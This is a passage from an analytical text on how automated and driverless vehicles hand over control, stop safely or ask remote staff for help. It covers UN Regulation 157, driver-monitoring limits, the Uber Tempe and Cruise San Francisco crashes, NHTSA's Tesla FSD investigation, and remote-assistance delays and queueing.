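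Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal, in *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*, simulated a response of this kind. Their "cautious state" reduces a car's speed on a highway from 90 to 60 kilometers per hour and avoids unnecessary lane changes. A warning from other vehicles or roadside equipment triggers it, rather than a fault in the car's own sensors, but the warning is just as unreliable. When the car's sensors detected a stationary obstacle about 75 meters ahead, the cautious car had 4.5 seconds before a collision instead of 3.1, and it needed less than half the braking. If the warning is false, the car's own sensors find nothing and it speeds up again. Hasan and colleagues argue that this creates no risk of a rear-end collision because the car slows gently. That is plausible in light traffic, but less so if the driver behind is distracted.

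The most complete example of a graded response comes from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, where Aniculaesei and colleagues developed a monitor called a "dependability cage" for a self-driving delivery van. It runs alongside the driving software and checks two things. One is whether lidar detects an obstacle in a safe zone ahead of the van, whose size depends on speed and steering. The other is whether the camera image is sharp enough. If either check fails, the cage triggers an emergency stop and notifies a remote operator, who can choose between several modes:

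- In **full autonomous driving**, the van drives by itself with its normal safety distances.
- In **limited autonomous driving**, it drives by itself with a shorter safety distance while the operator watches live images and can stop it.
- In **remote manual driving**, the operator drives.

The limited mode is for cases such as a trash can that narrows the road. It is an unusual form of caution because it relaxes a safety limit and relies on the operator to compensate. This may be fine at walking pace, but at higher speeds the operator would face the same delays as anyone who must notice a problem and press a button.

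On a test track in Braunschweig, the team put a translucent bag over the van's camera. The cage detected the loss of sharpness and requested an emergency stop. Under the procedure, a remote operator identifies the problem, sends someone near the van to fix it, checks the live image and only then restores full autonomous driving. This division of work is sensible because a remote operator can't remove a bag. The blocked camera also supplied part of the operator's view, which is a good reason not to rely on remote driving when a vehicle's camera is blocked.

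In a second test, the van drove toward a stationary object at 5 to 20 meters per second, and the team reports that the cage requested an emergency stop one meter before impact. Even braking hard, at 8 meters per second squared, the van would need 1.6 meters to stop from the lowest speed and 25 meters from the highest, so a request at one meter would come too late to prevent a collision. The team may mean that the van stopped one meter from the object.

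The team generated the mode-switching software from a model that a program can check exhaustively. This check can show that the van is always in one of the permitted modes, as long as sensor and radio delays are negligible, but not that the sharpness check will catch a bad image. A sharp image that the software misreads would pass. The evaluation was qualitative, and the team did not report a rate of missed blockages or false alarms. The sharpness check also responds to darkness, because images are less sharp at night. The designers intended this, since the van is supposed to drive only in adequate light.

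## Handing control to a driver inside the vehicle

The delivery van in Braunschweig could stop and wait while someone took the bag off its camera, but a car on a highway usually has to keep moving while the person in the driver's seat takes over. At 130 kilometers per hour, the car covers 36 meters every second, so the driver (at Level 2) or the car (at Level 3) has to begin the handoff early for it to be safe.

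### Supervising a Level 2 car

Suppose a Level 2 car is traveling at 110 kilometers per hour toward a truck that has stopped in its lane. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 meters per second squared needs 113 meters to stop. But she can't tell whether the car has detected the truck and is about to brake. If she waits two more seconds to see whether it brakes, she needs 174 meters.

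Supervising is harder than driving in that the driver has to watch the road and also predict how the system will respond to it. Each time the system brakes correctly, she has a little more reason to wait before intervening. The United Nations covers these features in a separate regulation, No. 171, which treats them as Level 2 and calls them driver control assistance systems. It requires that their support not adversely affect the driver's control over the vehicle.

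A Level 3 driver need not watch the road, so the car has to detect every situation it can't handle and issue a takeover request while the driver still has time to respond.

### The takeover sequence in UN Regulation 157

The main international rule for such cars is UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping systems. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It covers only roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic.

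The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 kilometers per hour. In June 2022, a UN forum adopted amendments that raised the limit to 130 and added lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland's expert had opposed the higher speed in earlier talks because the country was revising its traffic rules based on the 60 km/h limit.

The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and prescribes this sequence:

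1. The car issues the request. For an unplanned event, such as bad weather or missing lane markings, it must do so as soon as it detects the problem. For an event it knows about in advance, such as a highway exit, it must do so early enough that it could still stop before the exit if the driver never responded. Any film or game on the car's own screens switches off at the same moment.
2. The car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it generally may not stop during this phase unless something is in the way.
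3. After four seconds at the latest, the car escalates the request.
4. If the driver has still not taken over, the car begins a minimal risk maneuver, no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. It turns on the hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 meters per second squared.
5. The car stops in the safest place it can reach. This may be the hard shoulder if the car is capable of changing lanes by itself, and otherwise it is the car's own lane. The system then switches off, and the driver can't use it again until after the next engine start.

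The table shows how far, in meters, a car travels during this sequence if it doesn't slow down for the first 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 meters per second squared.

| Speed | First 4 seconds | First 10 seconds | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 67 | 167 | 35 | 201 |
| 100 km/h | 111 | 278 | 96 | 374 |
| 130 km/h | 144 | 361 | 163 | 524 |

At 130 kilometers per hour, the car therefore has to announce an exit more than half a kilometer ahead, which is easy with a map. When something unplanned happens, the car can't count on the driver for the first 361 meters and must be able to handle whatever it meets in that distance.

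The car may go only as fast as its sensors allow in the current conditions, so it has to slow down in fog. If a collision is imminent, which the regulation defines as needing braking of at least 5 meters per second squared to avoid, the car has to brake or swerve by itself. It can't rely on a takeover request, because someone who was watching a film a second ago isn't ready to avoid a crash.

The arrangement is weakest when an essential system fails, such as the power supply or the brakes. The car may then begin the minimal risk maneuver immediately, and the regulation allows for the possibility that the car can no longer meet the other requirements.

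GlobalAutoRegs also lists a later supplement to the regulation, so some details may have changed since 2023.

### How long drivers take to respond

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency. Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 miles per hour, with and without a distracting task, and took over when the system asked them to. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car at that speed would travel 59 to 804 meters. Distracted drivers took longer, and their times varied more.

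The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that designers should consider the range of takeover times instead of just the average. If a car allowed exactly the median time, half of the handoffs would fail.

Under Regulation 157, a car traveling at 130 kilometers per hour could begin braking after 10 seconds and stop after 19. The slowest driver in the experiment took longer than that to respond, so the car would already have stopped, possibly in a lane with moving traffic. However, nobody in the experiment had a reason to hurry, and a request that escalated after four seconds would probably have produced fewer very late responses.

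Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found much shorter times, averaging just under three seconds, in a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, many of which used urgent situations. People responded faster when the situation was more urgent and when the request included a sound or vibration, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. However, the participants knew they were in an experiment on automated driving, so they had more reason to expect a request than someone on their fortieth uneventful commute.

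A fast response can also be a poor one. A driver who has only three seconds may well respond in time, but by braking hard without checking the mirror.

### Hands on the wheel and awareness of the traffic

Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver steers, brakes or switches off the automation. Some also record when the driver first looks up and when their hands reach the wheel. The driver can do all of these things before knowing what is happening around the car.

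Suppose a driver takes the wheel three seconds after a request but doesn't know where the other vehicles are until five seconds later. At 130 kilometers per hour, she drives 181 meters in that time. If the request came because her lane is about to end, she might steer into a motorcycle that the car's sensors had been tracking. It would have been safer for the car to keep control for those five seconds.

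Regulation 157 lets the driver end the automation by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. It also requires the off switch to have protection against accidental use, such as a double press. These conditions show fairly reliably that the driver intends to drive, but it is much harder to detect whether the driver understands the situation.

Even a driver who is watching the road may respond too late. Victor and colleagues tested this on a track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Their 76 participants supervised a highly reliable system for about 30 minutes, until it failed to avoid a stationary object in the lane, either a dummy car or a bag. Twenty-one participants (28 percent) hit the object although they were looking at it, probably because they expected the car to deal with it. Telling participants about the system's limits beforehand did not prevent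 these crashes.

### Driver monitoring

A driver monitoring system checks whether the person in the driver's seat can take over. Older systems measure small forces on the steering wheel. They may miss a lightly resting hand, and a weight hung on the wheel can fool them. Newer systems use a camera in the cabin to follow the driver's eyes, eyelids and head.

Under Regulation 157, the car must issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also detect at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, that the driver has been available within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver and issues a takeover request no more than 15 seconds later.

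A driver who fell asleep just after passing this check could therefore stay asleep for 55 seconds before the car began to stop (30 until the warning, 15 more until the request and 10 more until the maneuver). At 130 kilometers per hour, the car would cover two kilometers in that time. This is tolerable at Level 3 because the car is doing the driving. A Level 2 car would travel that distance without a competent supervisor, so it needs a faster check.

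According to Digital Trends, Tesla's manual says that vision-based driver monitoring doesn't activate when the cabin camera is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. The car then has to rely on cruder signs, such as force on the wheel. Under Regulation 157, a Level 3 car that can't check the driver must treat the driver as unavailable and give a warning. Drivers are most likely to wear sunglasses in low sun, so the Tesla camera may stop checking them when glare is also degrading the cameras that watch the road.

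In July 2026, someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep while traveling at about 100 kilometers per hour on the Trans-Canada Highway, with two children in the car. On October 13, a Tesla drove through a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. Digital Trends, which describes both cases, says investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on. If it was, the driver monitoring either did not detect that he was asleep or did not wake him in time.

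There is reasonable evidence that monitoring changes drivers' behavior. In the experiment by Victor and colleagues, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, followed 14 people driving with Tesla's older Autopilot system for a month in 2024. The cars issued 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, and drivers usually responded within seconds. But a driver can satisfy a steering sensor with a nudge and go back to the phone, so a quick response to a warning is weak evidence of attention.

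It is less clear whether monitoring reduces crashes. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. The recall's software update made the visual alerts more prominent and allowed the car to suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. Four months later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate, citing its own tests and crashes in cars that already had the update. The update may still have prevented other crashes. Nobody has published a comparison of crash rates per mile for similar drivers with and without the stricter monitoring, which would settle the question.

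### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. The safety driver behind the wheel had a job much like a Level 2 driver's, because she had to notice by herself when the system was making a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

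| Time before impact | What the system did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected an object, then classified it by turns as a vehicle, something unknown and a bicycle | Was looking down, toward her phone |
| 1.2 s | Recognized that a collision was imminent, but delayed any response for one second | Looked up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 s | Began to slow gently and sounded an alert | |
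| 0.02 s | | Took hold of the steering wheel |

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 meters away and could have stopped in about 30 meters. But each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was about to cross the car's path.

Uber had added the one-second delay because the system produced false alarms, and braking hard for each of them would have been dangerous too. It had also designed the system to leave the response to the driver, rather than brake at full force, when full braking could no longer prevent a collision. Braking at 7 meters per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to below 20. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving.

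The alert came when the car was about four meters from Herzberg, too late for even an attentive driver to respond. A driver watching the road could have braked much earlier. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. The car had a camera pointed at the driver, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier.

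Both the driver and Uber are responsible, but the finding about Uber matters more for design. The company left the emergency response to a driver whom nobody was monitoring, and gave her an alert she could not use.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

The Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating also involve warnings that came too late, but in cars that millions of people own. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD on October 17, 2024, based on four crashes. In one, according to the CarComplaints.com article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian.

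The investigation concerns what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced the system by software update in mid-2021, when the company began to do without radar. The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla submitted a report on the crash to the agency on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the system the next day.

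On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall. The number of vehicles covered rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754, with two more model years included. By then the agency had counted nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured, and was looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

The agency had already reviewed crashes in which the alert was missing or came at the last moment, and it learned of more from Tesla's answers. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The two failures make each other worse, because a driver who isn't warned of poor visibility has no particular reason to suspect that the car has missed the vehicle in front.

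Tesla concluded that its update, had it been in place, might have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA said in March that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and that its concerns also covered the updated version. It also suspects there were more crashes than it knows of, because gaps in Tesla's data and labeling prevented a consistent search for them.

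Outsiders can check little of this. Tesla's 2025 follow-up response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In March 2026, Tesla asked for confidentiality again, this time for marked material in a submission about eight of the incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

The most informative public document is NHTSA's letter to Tesla of July 2, 2026, which contains 24 requests. In one, the agency asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether it tested the effect on drivers. Without the chime, only someone already looking at the screen will notice the alert. Tesla may have had too many false alerts and wanted to make them less annoying, but it has given no public reason. NHTSA also asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections and unnecessary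 braking in poor visibility, and whether this caused the system to miss more real hazards. Uber made the same compromise between false detections and missed hazards with its one-second delay.

In the letter, the agency also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of camera-only cars. The title is suggestive, but the contents are not public, and an engineer may have written it to argue for a position that others at the company had good reason to reject. In April 2025, Tesla told investors that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates the problem with glare. The agency has asked for the test results and an assessment of whether the method would have helped in each crash.

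Several requests deal with what drivers believe about FSD. The letter lists 15 public statements, including a post from Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each one is accurate. These statements matter for the handoff because a driver who has read that the car can handle a whiteout is less likely to take over when there is some glare. The agency also asks which activities Tesla considers acceptable while FSD is on, and how they affect the time a driver needs to intervene.

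The letter counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any point in the 15 seconds before the crash began, even if the car handed over control or the driver grabbed the wheel two seconds before impact. This definition is useful beyond this case because, without it, a system that always switched itself off at the last moment would have no crashes counted against it.

Tesla had until August 12 to respond. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those on the individual crashes, alert design and the radar document. The answer about the chime was still due on August 12. Digital Trends' October timeline lists no recall or decision since the March upgrade.

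### Should manufacturers skip Level 3?

Some companies decided that handoffs to a resting driver would never be safe enough. In 2013, Google let employees use an automated highway driving system and filmed them napping, putting on makeup and handling their phones at 56 miles per hour. The project, now called Waymo, gave up on handoffs and concentrated on cars that need no driver. Ford said in 2017 that it would skip Level 3. The argument is that better automation can make handoffs worse because people become less ready to take over.

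This is persuasive, but much of the evidence for it comes from people who were supposed to be watching the road, including the Google employees, the safety driver in Tempe and the participants on Victor's test track. Their failures count most directly against Level 2, which manufacturers sell in far greater numbers than Level 3 and which hardly anyone proposes to skip. Defenders of Level 3 can reasonably say that it removes the task people are worst at, which is watching for rare errors. The driver gets a clear request to take over, with at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop.

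The better objection is that the car may stop in traffic if the driver doesn't respond. Regulation 157 allows a car that can't change lanes by itself to stop in its own lane. A driver approaching it from behind at 130 kilometers per hour, who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 meters per second squared, needs 147 meters to stop. In a slow-moving traffic jam, the same maneuver mostly just delays other drivers.

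The case for skipping Level 3 is therefore weak at 60 kilometers per hour and fairly strong at 130, unless the car can reliably reach the shoulder. A car that can always do so is close to Level 4, and its takeover request mainly helps avoid an unnecessary stop. One reason to keep the driver on call even then is that driving safely for another 20 seconds is a much easier engineering problem than finishing the trip.

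Too few people have used Level 3 cars for crash records to settle the dispute. Honda leased 100 in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, for speeds up to 60 kilometers per hour and later 95. It left the system out of the revised S-Class that it presented in January 2026 and focused on a Level 2 system instead. BMW has offered a similar Level 3 feature for traffic jams. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, one for speeds up to 50 kilometers per hour and the other up to 80, both on designated roads.

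These speeds are all well below the 130 kilometers per hour that Regulation 157 permits. More cars may follow in China, which published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on July 30, 2026, according to Digital Trends. The standard takes effect in July 2027 and covers how the car responds to hazards and interacts with the driver. Outside organizations will run confirmatory tests.

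## Driverless vehicles that stop or ask remote staff for help

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so when it cannot continue, its automated driving system (ADS) has to choose a place to stop and drive there. If the car only needs help interpreting a scene, it can request that help from a person in a control center. Both arrangements work reasonably well for one car on a quiet street but are much less reliable next to an ambulance or when hundreds of cars need help at the same time.

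### Three ways to stop

The international standard for minimal risk maneuvers, ISO 23793-1, applies to light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), a study from Keio University in Japan, lists the standard's three types of stop.

| Type | What the car does | What it has to sense | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes without following the lane | Obstacles ahead | Wherever it comes to rest |
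| In-lane stop | Brakes and steers to stay in its lane | Obstacles and lane markings | In a traffic lane |
| Road-shoulder stop | Changes lanes, then brakes | Obstacles, markings, traffic alongside and the shoulder | Out of the traffic |

A straight stop needs the least sensing, but it is risky on a bend. A car that brakes from 100 kilometers per hour at 4 meters per second squared travels 96 meters before it stops. If it didn't steer on a curve with a radius of 1 kilometer, it would drift 4.6 meters sideways over that distance, which is more than a lane's width.

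Under the first part of ISO's standard, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the aim is for the car to stop as safely as it can rather than as quickly as possible. The car may break traffic rules to do so, for instance by stopping in a lane. Once it begins the maneuver, it cannot return to normal driving by itself. The standard does not cover how the car should detect a failure or decide to stop, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes.

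### Stopping after a sensor failure

A sensor failure that forces a car to stop may also limit how it can stop. The simulated car in the Keio study has one lidar, eight radars and four cameras. Without its forward cameras, it can't detect lane markings, so the researchers advise against any maneuver that needs steering. Without the camera on the right, it can't judge whether the shoulder is usable. If lidar and radar both fail in one direction, it can't measure traffic there, so the researchers have it drive as if a vehicle were in the blind area.

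The new strategy was tested in three simulated highway scenarios. In one, a car traveling at 22 meters per second had lost its rear sensing, and another car was approaching from 50 meters behind at 30 meters per second. When the first car simply braked at 4 meters per second squared, the car behind hit it. With the new strategy, the first car held its speed at first, slowed only when the vehicle ahead of it did, and stopped without a collision.

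Some arithmetic shows why holding speed helps. The driver behind is assumed to react after 2 seconds and then brake at 4 meters per second squared. If the first car brakes at once, the gap has shrunk to 26 meters by the time that driver reacts, and the speed difference has doubled to 16 meters per second. If the first car holds its speed, the driver behind can match it with 26 meters to spare. (The study puts the collision at 2.75 seconds, but its stated speeds and distances imply more than 3.)

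In another scenario, the car lost its forward sensing while following a vehicle 100 meters ahead. It assumed that this vehicle had stopped dead, and came to rest 1.3 meters short of the assumed position, with another car close behind. The researchers acknowledge that braking for an imagined obstacle can cause a rear-end collision. Not braking soon enough is also a risk, because a car that is blind both ahead and behind may hold its speed for up to five seconds. At 22 meters per second, it would cover 110 meters of road that it can no longer sense.

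In the third scenario, the car lost sensing only on its left. It waited for a gap on the right, changed lanes twice and stopped on the shoulder. The researchers hand-picked all three scenarios, with total sensor failures and cooperative drivers behind the car, and compared their strategy with plain braking in only one. The scenarios support the claim that immediate hard braking can be the wrong response, but they don't show how often the new strategy would prevent a crash.

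### Driving on with reduced function

A car that has lost one of its two power supplies, or some of its sensing range, may still be able to drive slowly. It can narrow its operational design domain (ODD) and keep going. ISO reserves the minimal risk maneuver for cars that cannot do this. Even after stopping, a car may be able to "limp" to a better place. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) examines this option for privately owned cars.

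Limping is most attractive when a car has stopped in a highway lane. If a shoulder begins 500 meters ahead, the car can reach it in one minute at 30 kilometers per hour, whereas a tow truck might take 20 minutes to arrive. If a slow car and a stationary one faced the same risk of being hit per minute, limping would cut the total risk by 95 percent.

Trying to move a stopped car remotely can also make matters worse. Kröger and Brettin point out that the operator could lose the connection halfway, the fault could make the car swerve into a faster lane, or the movement could confuse drivers who expect the car to stay put. The operator may have to choose between two unacceptable risks. Kröger and Brettin therefore suggest keeping automated cars off roads where a minimal risk maneuver could not end in an acceptable place, even if the cars can drive there well. This would probably exclude some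 long tunnels and bridges without shoulders.

The analysis is based on nearly 30 causes of a minimal risk maneuver. A group of at most eight people worked out the possible sequences of events for five of these causes in two brainstorming sessions. This method is useful for finding gaps in procedures, but it gives no probabilities.

### Does every stopped car count as minimal risk?

ISO's definition of the minimal risk condition covers only the risk of a crash. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) objects that a stopped car can endanger people without crashing. Its main example is a robotaxi that stopped in the road after a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, in 2026 and blocked an ambulance on its way to the victims. Emergency workers had to steer the robotaxi away by hand.

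Part of this dispute is about terminology, because a minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe, as Kröger and Brettin also point out. The substantive disagreement is about whose risk to count. A calculation of crash risk leaves out the danger to a patient waiting for a blocked ambulance.

The argument for stopping is that a car that can no longer interpret its surroundings could hurt someone if it kept moving. The incidents that Tandon and colleagues collected partly support this. Their table has 11 entries, and in several of them the vehicle should have stopped or stayed where it was. Robotaxis drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires, and one drove away from police officers during a traffic stop. They say the table is only a small sample, so it cannot show how often stops cause harm compared with how often they prevent it.

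Tandon and colleagues want cars to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police and firefighters. One system they cite recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 percent of the time, but under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. The car would also have to recognize who is entitled to give orders, because otherwise an impostor in a reflective vest could direct it into a crowd.

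Kröger and Brettin adopt a more practical approach from earlier work, judging stops by how often they happen, how risky the position is and how quickly somebody resolves them. If a fleet makes 100 in-lane stops a week and each lasts 10 minutes, it blocks lanes for 1,000 minutes. Cutting each stop to 2 minutes would reduce the total to 200 minutes, as would preventing 80 of the stops. The response time of remote staff is therefore also a safety measure.

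### The Cruise car that pulled over with a woman underneath

Pulling over can also be worse than staying in the lane. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath.

The car then moved again. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. After such an impact, the car was supposed to clear the lane, so it pulled toward the curb and dragged the woman about 20 feet. A camera on the side of the car had captured her legs, but the software did not keep track of her.

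The car caused the additional harm when it left its first stopping place, though Tandon and colleagues attribute that harm to a sudden stop. The Keio study describes a preference for stopping on the shoulder rather than in the traffic lane, which is sensible after a sensor fault. After a collision, however, the car first has to establish that nobody is under it or in front of it. If it can't, it should stay where it is, because moving could injure someone, which is much worse than blocking a city street for a few minutes.

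This rule also has a drawback, since a car that stayed put after every light bump would block many lanes for no reason. Cruise's software had to distinguish serious collisions from trivial ones, and it based that judgment on an incorrect reconstruction of the crash. In November 2023, the company recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after a collision like this one. By then, California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise did not fully disclose the dragging at first, which damaged its standing with regulators as much as the crash itself did. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

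A remote operator could not have prevented the dragging, because the car pulled over without waiting for an answer. Someone watching the side camera might have noticed the woman's legs, but only if the car had stayed still long enough.

### How remote assistance works

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators how their remote assistance works. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and the senator published the letter together with those of other companies. The robotaxi company Motional described the process in most detail:

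1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as unusual traffic controls at a drop-off point. It stops safely and sends a request, with information about the scene and a plan of its own.
2. An operator looks at the scene through the car's outside cameras. Motional's staff have no access to the cameras or microphones inside.
3. The operator approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area.
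4. The ADS checks the suggestion against what its sensors measure at that moment. If there is an object in the path, it does not go.
5. If the operator can't resolve the situation, the car stays where it is, and Motional may send someone to it.

The ADS does all the steering and braking, so the operator's answer doesn't have to arrive within a fraction of a second, but it can still be out of date. If an operator takes five seconds to decide that a crossing is clear, a cyclist riding at 5 meters per second covers 25 meters in that time. The final check is supposed to catch this. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, also blocks commands that have expired.

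All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), his office's report on their answers, gives a counterexample. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

The onboard check can reject a path that leads into an obstacle, because the car can measure the obstacle. But if the car asks for help because it can't tell whether a stop sign applies, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer from the operator, whose judgment is then the only protection.

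Phil Koopman, an engineer and longtime critic of the industry, goes further, saying that all robotaxis have remote drivers. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026), he argues that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote staff are acceptably safe in combination. Calling the staff drivers obscures a difference, because they cannot brake for a child who runs into the road. But the school bus case supports his main point, since testing either the car or the operator alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

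### Remote driving, delay and lost connections

In remote driving, steering and braking are delayed because the image takes time to reach the remote driver and the command takes time to return. The table shows how far a vehicle travels during these two delays, excluding the driver's reaction time.

| Total delay | At 10 mph | At 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 1.3 m | 4.0 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 2.2 m | 6.7 m |
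| 1 second | 4.5 m | 13.4 m |

The senator's report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard setting a comparable limit for remote assistance. Tesla told the senator that its staff can take control of a robotaxi and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. The low speed keeps the distances in the table short, but Tesla gave no figures for the delay, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual distance.

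A remote operator, however skilled, cannot control a vehicle when the connection fails. A remotely driven vehicle therefore needs an automatic stop that works without the connection, and it may have to stop using the same faulty sensors that made remote driving necessary.

If a vehicle loses its connection to remote assistance, the only effect should be that its question goes unanswered. Interiano writes that if nobody responds to an Aurora truck, for any reason, it makes a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars stop if they lose the connection during a request, which the company describes as extra caution. Stopping is reasonable for one car, but mobile networks tend to fail for many users at once. In August 2023, about 10 Cruise robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach neighborhood and blocked its narrow streets. Cruise blamed heavy phone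 traffic from a music festival. A car that can still drive safely should therefore keep going until it is out of the way.

### What operators disclosed in 2026

The companies gave widely different answers about location and delay. The delays in the table are one-way and come mostly from the senator's report.

| Company | Where the staff work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
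| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | United States | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms |

These figures measure network delay and leave out the time a car waits for a free operator. The senator had asked for the total time from the car's request until a person begins to respond. When many cars ask for help at once, the wait can grow to many minutes, making a 100-millisecond difference between Arizona and Manila irrelevant. The companies' public answers do not include these waiting times, and all seven refused to say how often their vehicles ask for help.

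Waymo, the largest operator, gave the most information about staffing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 people were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per person. Waymo emphasizes that these staff do not watch the cars continuously and only answer requests, which the ADS can reject. About half of them work in the Philippines. They hold local driver's licenses rather than US ones, which the senator criticizes. (Rules on where remote staff may work and what qualifications they need belong to the discussion of the law.)

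The 70 people include a team that handles crashes and works only in the United States. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only this team could move a stopped vehicle. Fewer than 70 people can therefore do more than give advice if many cars are stuck at once.

The work is monotonous until something goes wrong, and Kröger and Brettin expect more errors when heavy demand suddenly follows a quiet period. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes.

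Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote sessions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent, because its cars have become better at going around them. The company did not give the number of sessions, so the total workload may not have fallen if other kinds of requests grew.

### How a queue builds up

Operators can look after many vehicles because requests usually come at different times. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which a fleet manager watches many vehicles and passes problems to remote operators, who each deal with one vehicle at a time. Some operators may be able to handle more than one. In an experiment with simulated road works, *Introducing ROADS* (2025) found that people could handle several requests in parallel within certain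 limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. The participants were alert, which operators late in a night shift may not be.

The trouble starts when one event makes many cars ask at once. Assume that a fleet has 1,000 vehicles and 40 staff, that each answer takes 30 seconds, and that each vehicle sends 6 requests an hour. The staff can answer 40 × 120 = 4,800 requests an hour, but 6,000 arrive. After an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait

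1,200 / 4,800 = 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes.

With 4 requests per vehicle per hour, the same staff would have time to spare, and the average wait would be under five seconds if requests arrived at random. Raising the number of requests by half therefore increases the wait from seconds to 15 minutes, and it keeps growing until the surge ends.

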